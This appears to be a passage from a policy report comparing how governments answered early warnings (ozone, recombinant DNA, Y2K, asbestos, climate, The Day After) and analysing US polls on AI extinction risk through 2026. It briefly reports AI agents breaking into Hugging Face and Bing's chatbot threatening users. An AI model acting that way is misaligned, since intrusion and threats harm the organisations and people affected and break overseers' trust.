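Writers disagree about whether thirteen years was fast. The subtitle of *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* describes an "immediate global response" to the 1974 warning, while Mégie (2006) stresses that international rules took until the mid-1980s. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) treats CFCs as a case of acting too late and predicts thousands of extra skin cancers over fifty years. Farman writes in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that nobody was killed or harmed,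 "by good fortune rather than good judgement". No doctor can trace a particular skin cancer to CFCs, so governments did act before harm was visible, though perhaps too late to prevent all of it.

Biologists took precautions with recombinant DNA, made by splicing genes from one species into another, without anything striking to prompt them. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists objected, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, ranked experiments by their likely danger and matched each rank to a level of containment. The strictest levels used weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the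 laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in June 1976.

The biologists had unusual advantages. They understood the danger better than anyone else, they controlled the research, and most of those in the United States depended on one government funder that could enforce rules. The pause delayed their work by only months. The guidelines did not bind private companies, but few companies were doing this research in 1976, so the gap mattered little.

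The history of asteroid detection shows that a dramatic event can move policymakers even when it injures no one. In 1980 a team led by Luis and Walter Alvarez argued that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. In 1992 a NASA working group proposed a telescope survey to find large asteroids that might hit the earth, but the survey got little money. Then in July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks, some as large as the earth. A committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA for a survey plan that same week, and in 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer wide within ten years. This fits the theory of focusing events well, because astronomers already had a proposal when the comet struck.

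The Year 2000 bug came from programs that stored years as two digits. In 2000, a program working out the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 00 and get −60 instead of 40. Programmers had pointed this out since the 1970s, but most organizations did little about it until the second half of the 1990s. They then acted without a catastrophe to prompt them. They had a fixed deadline, and any engineer could set a test computer's clock forward and watch the program fail. Each company also had its own payroll and billing to protect, which helps to explain why businesses paid so much for prevention.

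### Acting after the damage, or hardly at all

The history of asbestos shows that visible harm does not always lead to prompt action. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898, when British inspectors reported on the dust that asbestos workers breathed. Britain did not regulate the dust until 1931 or ban asbestos completely until 1999, although workers were dying for most of that time. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, typically appears decades after exposure, so people who breathed the dust before the ban will continue to die for many years.

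The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* argues that lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than lack of trusted information. Firms know they will bear the immediate costs of prevention, while the benefits come later to people no one can yet identify. Misplaced certainty that a product was harmless also delayed action in most of the cases the report examines.

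The warnings about climate change began much like those about ozone. Scientists identified long-lived gases with global effects and explained the mechanism before the damage was obvious. A 1979 report to the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. In the hot summer of 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate that warming had begun, and the subject reached the front pages. Governments signed a treaty in 1992 without binding cuts, and by the early 2020s fossil fuel emissions were more than 50% above their 1990 level. Few people in government can have been unaware of the problem, but fossil fuels ran most of the economy and were harder to replace than spray cans, which had cheap substitutes in 1978.

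Pandemic experts also had governments' attention, at least formally. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up, warned that a fast-moving respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people. A month later the Global Health Security Index rated the United States and Britain the best prepared of 195 countries. Both later suffered heavy losses from Covid. South Korea had lost 38 people to MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015, and had then changed its law so that laboratories could get new tests approved quickly in an emergency. When Covid arrived, it was testing widely within weeks. A small outbreak at home seems to have prepared South Korea better than years of expert warnings prepared countries that had not had one.

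### A nuclear war on television

Campaigners sometimes hope that a vivid depiction of a disaster can move people as a real one would. Yudkowsky similarly guessed that a Hollywood film would set off any general panic about AI. The best-studied test is *The Day After*, an ABC television film about ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri during and after a nuclear war. About 100 million Americans watched it on November 20, 1983, according to Overpeck's *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (2012).

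Many writers assume that *The Day After* was influential. Physicians for Social Responsibility, in *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018), credits it with a major role in shaping American opinion about nuclear weapons, and The Nation's *It's Time to Face Up to Our Nuclear Reality* presents it as a turning point for foreign policy. Powell, in a master's thesis on nuclear fears, quotes the historian Andrew Hunt, who calls its influence "impossible to overstate".

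Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random national samples before and after the film *The Day After* was broadcast, all on the same evening. Views on armaments and nuclear war did not shift. The one surprise was a gain for President Reagan, whose supporters had feared that the film would turn people against his policies.

Fiske's *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) reviewed dozens of studies of the film. The studies used local, national and classroom samples and measured attitudes from minutes to months afterwards. None found an effect on policy preferences. The film made nuclear war more salient for several weeks, even to people who hadn't watched it, so the publicity may have mattered more than the film. People also became more pessimistic about food, medical care and their own chances of surviving a war.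 Some called antinuclear groups, mostly for information. Helplines had prepared for many distressed viewers, but Overpeck found that they received few calls.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects by asking about more than policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, more people intended to act against nuclear war, but they also felt less able to make a difference and had less desire to survive a nuclear war. Fiske had reported no change in people's sense of political effectiveness. Different questions and samples may explain the discrepancy. Events outside the film may also have contributed, since new American missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the broadcast.

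*The Day After* had little room to change opinion on arms control. Fiske cites 77% support for a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, and most people already expected to die if war came. In one Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average. Yet most Americans seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing about it. The few who did act thought about the danger often and believed citizens could help prevent it. The film made people think about nuclear war but gave them no reason to feel they could stop it.

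Polls can't measure the film's effect on Reagan, who had the most power over the weapons. He wrote in his memoirs that it left him "greatly depressed". Overpeck notes that he nevertheless kept to his plan to put missiles in Europe and sped up research into missile defense, and concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy. Four years later, Reagan signed a treaty eliminating those missiles. The film may have influenced him slowly, but so may the war scares of 1983 and a new Soviet leader, and nobody can separate their effects.

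### When the disaster doesn't come

Very few important computer systems failed on January 1, 2000. Some people concluded that the Y2K repairs had been a waste, and they could point to countries that had spent little and also had few problems. Defenders of the spending replied that those countries relied less on old programs and received corrected software from foreign suppliers. There is no way to test what would have happened without the repairs. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reported that the European Environment Agency put the Y2K bug on a list of possible false alarms to examine later.

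The recombinant DNA case is also hard to judge. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s as experiments went ahead without accidents, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret signing it. The lack of accidents may mean that the danger was never serious, or that the early containment worked while scientists were still learning. Ozone is easier to judge because scientists could measure the chlorine and the ozone separately and confirm the mechanism after governments had acted on it.

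A warning can also be worth acting on even if it turns out to be wrong. Early in 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and every previous new flu strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinating the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and the program caused some illnesses and deaths. Hansen and Tickner recount the case in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

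The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented damage on that scale entirely, the program was worth its price at any probability above

$135 million ÷ $3,900 million ≈ 3.5%.

If vaccination could have prevented only half the damage, the threshold was about 7%. Officials had reason to think the chance was higher than either figure, though this calculation leaves out the harm from the vaccine. One adviser suggested a more cautious option, making the vaccine but storing it until the virus spread, which is the kind of correctable decision Collingridge favored. The director of the Center for Disease Control thought distribution would then take too long.

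Swine flu is one of only four false alarms that Hansen and Tickner accept as genuine, out of 88 proposed by critics of regulation. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the evidence on another third was unsettled. The researchers counted a false alarm only if a government had regulated and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that they applied questionable criteria and labeled many highly uncertain risks as real. His objection has merit as a criticism of the low count, because harmlessness is hard to prove. A strict test will therefore find few false alarms, and the unsettled third could contain many more. The study does show that critics often call a warning false before the evidence is settled.

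It also leaves out alarms that the public acted on but governments didn't. After a small 1998 study suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, many British parents refused the vaccine. Health agencies rightly kept recommending it despite public concern, and large studies later found no link.

All these comparisons suffer from hindsight. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most of its cases are warnings that people failed to heed, and it chose them after the damage was known. The seven dangers in the table are also famous for how they turned out. To learn how often early warnings deserve a response, researchers would need to list the warnings that credible experts gave in, say, 1970, including the forgotten ones, and check how each turned out. The seven cases can suggest what helps or hinders a response, but they can't show how often governments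 respond in time.

### What AI has in common with these cases

People on several sides of the AI debate already use these precedents. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. The letter argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies, and gave human cloning as an example. In 2017 the institute had held a meeting on AI principles at Asilomar, where the biologists had met. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), asks whether people who spotted an asteroid due to hit the earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution.

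AI shares some features with the dangers that governments handled early. A few companies build the most capable models, much as a few chemical firms made most CFCs, and some of the loudest warnings come from people who do the research, as in 1974. Engineers can also provoke worrying behavior in a test, as they could with the Year 2000 bug. The break-in at Hugging Face gave people a concrete incident to examine before any catastrophe.

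Russell's analogy works as an argument about lead time, but it assumes what is in dispute. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and check one another's figures, and the Year 2000 bug had a known date. Researchers have no comparable calculation for loss of control over AI. A test that makes a model misbehave shows that a failure is possible, but not when or whether it would become a disaster.

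The economics of AI look more like those of climate change. AI already has investors, workers and customers who would lose from restrictions, and no substitute offers the same benefits without the risk. The Asilomar scientists gave up a few months of experiments, whereas an AI company that stops alone may lose its market to a competitor.

Cost seems to explain more of the seven cases than visible harm does. Governments restricted spray cans and gene splicing before any harm was visible, and they tolerated asbestos while workers died. The Year 2000 bug is the exception, because firms paid for expensive repairs, but each was protecting itself. If AI follows the same pattern, governments and companies will adopt incident reporting, safety testing and better security fairly early, but they will resist limits on how capable models may become, even after people have been hurt.

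## Surveys: how awareness is measured and why the answers differ

How much people will pay or give up to limit AI depends partly on how seriously they take the risk, and surveys are the most direct way to measure that. But surveys taken within weeks of one another in late 2026 found that anywhere from about 1% to 73% of Americans were worried. Most of the gap comes from differences in how the questions were worded, and none of it from pollsters' mistakes.

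### Four surveys from late 2026

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest figure, which Quinnipiac got by asking people directly about a threat to human survival. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Quinnipiac's interviewers normally call random landline and mobile numbers, according to the notes to a May survey (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

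ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked people to rate several possible dangers of AI, including extinction, in a poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on public awareness of existential risk, instead asked people how humanity might end and counted those who brought up AI themselves. Its results appear in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. Gallup's long-running question, whose results appear in *Most Important Problem*, mentions neither AI nor extinction.

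| Pollster | Question | Sample and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned people are that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival" | 1,202 adults by telephone, September 24–27 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos | How high the risk is that the growth of AI will lead to human extinction | 2,545 adults from a randomly recruited online panel, October 9–13 | 33% "high risk" |
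| Existential Risk Observatory | "List three events, in order of probability", that could cause human extinction within 100 years | 300 adults from an opt-in online panel, August | 34% named AI |
| Gallup | "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" | About 1,000 adults by telephone, September | 1% named computers or technology |

One person could give all four answers without changing her mind. Suppose the pollsters reach Denise, who heard the radio interview about extinction. She tells Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, so she is part of the 73%. She rates the risk of extinction lower than "high", so she is not in the 33%. When the Observatory asks for three ways humanity might end, she remembers the interview and lists AI along with nuclear war and a pandemic, which puts her in the 34%. When Gallup calls, she talks about her rent and doesn't mention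 AI.

The 33% and 34% are close by coincidence and do not confirm each other. Someone who lists AI third may think it very unlikely to kill everyone, and someone who calls the risk high when Ipsos asks about it may never have thought of it before.

The figure of 73% also appeared in several 2026 polls as a measure of different concerns, which makes the results easy to confuse. *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reports that 73% of Americans were worried about the increased use of AI. In September, another Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In ABC's poll, 73% said there was a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems.

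Gallup's 1% also needs careful reading, because "Advancement of computers/technology" is Gallup's label for a group of answers that could include complaints about smartphones or social media. Gallup may also have counted an answer such as "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment instead. People can give more than one answer, so the September percentages add up to 133%. The government and poor leadership came first with 30%, followed by inflation with 13%. The technology category never rose above 1% from March to September.

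### What the Observatory counts

The Observatory counts people as aware if they mention AI, or something like it, anywhere in their three answers. "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" does not. This is a strict test because nobody suggests AI to the respondents.

Its strictness also excludes some well-informed people. An AI researcher who knows every argument about loss of control, but thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid are all more probable, would count as unaware. The result therefore mixes knowledge of the risk with a judgment of how likely it is compared with other risks. The measure can also include people who know little about the risk, since a person who writes "robots" after watching a film counts as aware.

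The Observatory has asked the question five times. With 300 people per survey, the usual formula for the margin of error at 34% gives

1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 300) ≈ 0.054, or about 5 points either way.

If someone repeatedly surveyed 300 people drawn at random, about 95% of the results would fall within about 5 percentage points of the true share. The margin of error for a change between two surveys is larger, because both results contain error.

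| Survey | Named AI | Margin of error | Change since the previous survey | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±4 | +5 | ±5 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 | +3 | ±5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 | +9 | ±6 |
| August 2026 | 34% | ±5 | +10 | ±7 |

The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be noise. The rise from 7% to 12% is borderline, while the two most recent increases are large enough that sampling error is unlikely to explain them.

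The Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is now rising faster than in the previous two years, but the series doesn't establish this. Awareness rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by about 1.25 points a month after that. The difference is 0.8 points a month, with a margin of error of about 1.1. The rise may well have sped up, and events in the summer of 2026 could explain it, but a steady rise would also fit these numbers.

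All these margins assume a random sample, which the Observatory did not have. It used Prolific, a website where people sign up to take studies for money, and included only adults in the United States who were fluent in English. Members of an opt-in panel like this probably spend more time online than the average American and may know more about AI. If so, 34% is too high for the country, and interviewing 3,000 of them instead of 300 would shrink the margin without correcting the error.

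Margins of error for other opt-in surveys have the same weakness. Rowland (2026), in *Poll*, describes a survey of 2,527 registered voters, recruited from an opt-in panel and by text message, with a stated margin of 1.95 points, which is what the formula gives for a random sample of that size. Even for random samples, the formula understates the error, because pollsters give some answers more weight to make the sample resemble the population, and this adds error. Quinnipiac includes this added error in its margins, so its May survey of 1,316 adults had a stated margin of 3.4 points rather than the 2.7 given by the simple formula.

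*Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Mercer and Lau, Pew Research Center, 2023) checked survey answers against sources such as government statistics and found that opt-in samples were about half as accurate on average as randomly recruited panels.

A trend can be more trustworthy than its individual points, because a constant bias cancels out when one survey is subtracted from another. If Prolific's members are always 10 points more aware than the public, the measured change is still correct. But the panel's membership can change over nearly four years. Its members may also have become more familiar with AI through the studies they take, and some may now let a chatbot write their answers. Such changes could raise measured awareness even if the public's awareness stayed the same.

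The Observatory itself calls the method rough, says that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own. Otto, who reported the December 2025 result, gave the same warning about the 24%. The title of the August post is less careful, since it says that 34% of "the US public" is aware. The series is reasonable evidence that more people connect AI with extinction than in 2022, but it only weakly supports any estimate of how many do.

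### An early lesson from 2023

The effects of question wording were already obvious in the spring of 2023, when polling on AI risk was new. On April 14, the research organization Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 US adults online, partly to check whether it could reproduce results the polling company YouGov had just published.

The two surveys roughly agreed on support for a pause in some AI research. Rethink Priorities found 51% in favor, while YouGov had found between 58% and 61% across three wordings. But when Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives, 72% said little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot or more.

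A month later, Reuters and Ipsos asked more than 4,400 adults whether AI posed risks to humanity, and 61% agreed while 22% disagreed, according to i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk*. The public can't have become that much more frightened in four weeks. A person can readily agree that AI threatens humanity and then go back to worrying about something else. Rethink Priorities asked about daily life and so measured how often the fear bothers people, which most polls on extinction don't measure.

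Answers to the survey also depended on the time limit. About 9% of respondents thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so within fifty. The Observatory asks about the next hundred years, and Quinnipiac asks about "future AI systems" without any date, which makes it easier to say yes.

When Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the single most likely cause of extinction from a list, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. That same month, the Observatory asked without a list, and 12% named AI. A list normally helps people think of an answer, but the Observatory still got the higher figure, probably because it accepts three answers per person and people named AI more often second or third than first.

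### Worry and likelihood

A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can call it unlikely and still be very concerned, just as most people would refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. Questions about worry therefore produce higher figures than questions about likelihood, even when respondents are thinking clearly.

The rest of the wording matters as well. In November 2023, YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". When it asked about this in late 2024, 36% were very or somewhat concerned, according to MarketingProfs. Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 is about twice as high. Opinion probably changed in between, but Quinnipiac also asked about something milder, whether AI could "potentially threaten" survival, which includes threats that people overcome. Nobody has asked both questions of the same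 people at the same time, so we don't know how much of the difference is due to the wording.

The reported level of concern also depends on which answers a writer adds together. In a mid-September 2026 poll for Politico, the British firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* adds these up and reports that 63% see at least a moderate risk. A less alarming article could have reported that 17% think it almost certain, or that 37% see at least a significant risk. The 37% figure is close to the 33% who told ABC's pollsters that the risk was high.

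The cutoff also changes who appears to be worried. In The Blaze's breakdown by 2024 vote, 17% of both left and right answered "almost certain". But 43% of the left and 34% of the right answered "significant" or worse, and 72% and 61% answered "moderate" or worse. In the same fortnight, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Depending on which figure is chosen, these surveys could be used to show that the parties agree about AI or that they disagree.

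Even a careful question about extinction doesn't reveal which danger people have in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order from a YouGov survey taken a week earlier. Much of the concern about human survival may therefore be about misuse rather than loss of control. Some of it may also be a general dislike of AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March 80% of Americans were concerned about AI in general, not far above the 73% concerned about human survival in September.

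### Agreement, order and lists

People tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, particularly if they have no firm opinion. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence. In a well-known experiment, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% did. Another group heard the reverse statement, and about 57% agreed. Most people can't hold both opinions, so some respondents must have agreed out of habit or politeness.

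The Reuters question from May 2023 is open to this objection because people only had to agree that AI posed a risk. Offering two opposing answers helps. When Quinnipiac did so that year, 54% said AI would threaten humanity and 31% said it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. A majority still chose the threat, so agreement bias can't account for all of the alarm. However, someone who expects AI to do both has no good answer to an either/or question.

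In an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo, 61% of respondents thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, and more than half thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity (Android Central, 2025). The two shares add up to more than 110%, so at least a tenth of the sample must have said both. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because an AI less intelligent than humans could still launch missiles. But these respondents seem to have agreed with each statement separately rather than worked out a view of the future.

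Earlier questions can influence answers to later ones. If a pollster first asks whether the government should pause AI because it might be dangerous, people will have danger in mind when the next question is about extinction. YouGov changed its method in 2023 to avoid this. It first asked how likely AI and eight other possible causes were to end humanity, so that nobody had to take the danger for granted. It then asked people how concerned they were, unless they had called the outcome impossible.

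It makes sense not to ask people how concerned they are if they have already said that AI can't possibly end humanity, but skipping them can mislead anyone who compares the result with other polls. If 20% say this and half of the rest are concerned, then concerned people make up 50% of those asked but only 40% of the public.

Ratings of a risk also depend on which other risks the survey asks about. ABC's pollsters asked about extinction alongside hacking, job losses, dependence on AI for decisions and economic inequality, and more than half of Americans saw a high risk of each of the other four. Extinction may seem remote next to hacking, which happens every day, so people asked only about extinction might rate it higher.

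Lists affect answers most on questions about priorities. Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested this in *Science* in 1987 with the question about the country's most important problem. Without a list, only 2.4% of people named any of four rather obscure issues, such as the energy shortage and the quality of public schools. Another group saw a list of those four issues and was free to name something else, but 60% chose from the list.

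The same thing happens today even with inflation, which people don't need to be reminded of. Rowland reports that in October 2026, 46% of voters put inflation in their top three issues from a list of 21, while 13% named it to Gallup in September. Some of this gap arises because voters could pick three issues from the list, while most people give Gallup only one or two answers.

So Gallup's 1% doesn't prove that Americans are unaware of AI's risks. Nearly everyone knows about climate change, yet only 1% named it or any other environmental problem in September. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports that when Gallup asked registered voters about climate change directly in October, 29% called it extremely important to their vote. The gap is even larger for jobs. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative*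 (2026), 48% of adults were very concerned about people being unable to find work, and 50% about the role of AI in the economy. In Gallup's September survey, 1% named unemployment and 1% named technology.

### The AIMS survey

Academic researchers can hold these problems constant, though they can't remove them. One of the longer-running surveys is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people view AI and other minds. The institute ran the main survey in 2021 and 2023, and added a supplement in 2023 with more questions on risk and policy. About 3,500 Americans took part in total.

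The researchers repeat their questions word for word, so a change in the answers can't come from different wording. They also ask several questions about the same attitude and average the answers. For example, they ask separately whether AI may harm the respondent, other people in the United States, and future generations. Misreading one question then affects the result less than it would in a poll with a single question about extinction. The sample matches the census on characteristics such as age, sex, region and education.

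AIMS still has some of the usual weaknesses. Many of its questions use an agree-or-disagree scale, and its participants come from online panels. Matching the sample to the census can't correct for any special interest panel members have in technology. AIMS mainly covers views on the moral standing of AI, and extinction is a small part of it. The main surveys are two years apart, so they are better suited to measuring slow changes in attitude and can't show whether a particular event, such as a warning shot, changed opinion.

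### Which measure fits which step

The five steps from awareness to action need different questions, and pollsters have covered some of them much better than others.

Surveys do a poor job of measuring whether people have heard of the risk. The Observatory's question gives a rough minimum, because anyone who names AI as a cause of extinction must already have connected the two. The September Reuters/Ipsos survey provides a more direct measure, with 69% saying they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That figure is probably too high, since people like to appear informed. Researchers could get a better measure by describing several AI risks, including an invented one, and checking how many people claim to have heard of the invented one.

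Questions that offer several levels of risk, such as those asked by Public First and ABC's pollsters, give the best evidence of whether people think extinction is possible. The answers suggest that by autumn 2026 around a third of Americans thought the risk was substantial, and many more thought there was some risk. ABC's 33% is the most reliable national figure because the panel was large and randomly recruited.

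Quinnipiac's question measures worry, the third step. The 38% who were very concerned are more informative than the 73% who were very or somewhat concerned, because people who haven't thought about the subject can easily answer "somewhat concerned" out of politeness. Neither figure shows whether the worry lasts after the phone call, but pollsters could find out by repeating Rethink Priorities' question about daily life now.

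Gallup's question is the most demanding way to measure how people rank issues, and its results go back decades, but it is poor at detecting early changes. In a survey of 1,000 people, 1% is ten people, so AI could become a serious concern for many Americans before it appeared in Gallup's table. A question that allows more answers is more sensitive. In June 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 6% of 3,008 registered voters chose AI as one of their two top issues.

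In Jain's survey, expecting AI to end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on whether a voter treated it as a priority. Of all voters, 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 25% said so without ranking AI among their top issues. The remaining 2% or so did both, which is roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5% ranked AI that highly, though rounding makes these shares imprecise. Perhaps many of those who expected extinction think it is far off or that nobody can prevent it, as many Americans felt about nuclear war in the 1980s, and some may not have meant their answer.

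No opinion survey measures the last step, acting or voting. People can tell a pollster that AI will affect their vote without having to follow through. Search data record what people look up unprompted, though a search is a very small action. Exit polls get closer because they question people who have just voted, but a voter who chose a candidate for his position on drug prices could still tick AI safety if the form listed it.

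## How opinion moved from 2021 to late 2026, and what moved it

Poll answers depend so much on wording that only questions repeated in the same words can show whether opinion has changed. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* calls long-run comparable data on AI rare, and most of the available series cover AI in general rather than the risk of losing control of it. These series suggest that concern in the United States jumped in the first half of 2023 and rose again among young adults before the AI agent incidents of summer 2026. Most of the series changed surprisingly little in response to the incidents.

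### The jump after ChatGPT

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to its report *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

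| More concerned than excited | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. When Pew did its 2022 interviews two weeks later, concern had risen by only one point. It rose another 14 points over the following months, as millions of people tried the chatbot, Bing's version threatened some of its users, experts published open letters about extinction, and AI became a regular subject in the news. ChatGPT's release led to these events, but Pew's figures don't show which of them alarmed people.

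Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, so the cause must have reached young and old people about equally. National news coverage fits this pattern somewhat better than personal use of ChatGPT, which was much more common among the young.

Some of the alarm then faded. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who believed AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. In YouGov's polling, the share very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race seems to have fallen too, from just under half in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, though YouGov's new question order, adopted in 2023, could account for part of the drop. In March 2026, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* put the figure at 41%, but that survey asked whether "a technology" would end the human race and did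 not specify AI, so it doesn't usefully extend the series.

Pew's figure barely fell over the same period. Gallup asks people to judge AI's harm, while Pew asks how they feel about it, so perhaps people found AI less harmful than they had feared but still disliked how quickly it was spreading. Of the two trends, only Gallup's decline looks like the fourth stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, when public interest wanes.

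### Young adults and jobs

Pew found the same overall level of concern in 2026 as in 2023 because two large changes offset each other. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Some of this is turnover, since about a quarter of adults under 30 in 2026 had been too young for the 2023 survey. Margins of error are also wider for age groups than for the whole sample, but both changes look too large to be noise, and Gallup also found that concern rose among the young.

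In 2023, 30% of adults under 30 told Gallup that AI did more harm than good, compared with 40% of Americans overall. By 2026, the share had risen to 47% among adults under 30, while the overall share was 39%. The share of under-30s with at least some trust in companies to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a single year, and the share with none at all rose from 29% to 41%.

Expected job losses are the most likely reason. Pew found that the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share of all adults rose from 64% to 71%. Gallup found that the share of young adults who expected this over the next ten years rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026. In September 2026, CBS News reported that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. This is a correlation,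 and people who already dislike AI may be quicker to believe that it will put others out of work. Worry about one's own household also differed little by age. According to Lange and Rozen, 53% of Americans worried in June 2026 that AI would put them or someone they lived with out of work.

In Australia the rise was broader. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 64% of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, up from 52% in 2024, and that the trend was much the same across ages, incomes and levels of education. The question offers only two answers, so people who think the risks and benefits are about equal have to choose one, and a fairly small shift in opinion can change many of their answers at once. The Lowy Institute usually interviews people in March. If it did so in 2026, the rise came before the incidents.

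The Quinnipiac University Poll also reported in March 2026 that a growing number of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Americans did not feel better informed, however. 45% thought they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University, 2026, trend tables).

General concern about AI was already growing, at least among the young, before anyone had heard of an AI agent breaking into a company. Pew's survey ended on June 28, and the rise Quinnipiac measured had happened by March. The rise from 31% to 39% in Gallup's polling could have come before or after the incidents, because Gallup's article doesn't give the dates of its 2026 interviews.

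### What changed after the incidents

In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and reports of further incidents followed. In September several leading AI companies called for slower development. Social scientists would call each of these events a natural experiment, because they didn't arrange it but can estimate its effect by comparing measurements from before and after. The comparison works best if the question stays the same, the two measurements are close together and nothing else important happens in between.

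Pollsters repeated four questions over periods that included at least part of that summer. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked again in late September whether AI would do more harm or good in people's daily lives. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* covers an early October survey that repeated an August 2025 question about AI getting out of control. The Straits Times reported on a Reuters/Ipsos question about AI's impact on society, which pollsters began asking in March. In August, the Existential Risk Observatory repeated its question about extinction.

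| Question | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
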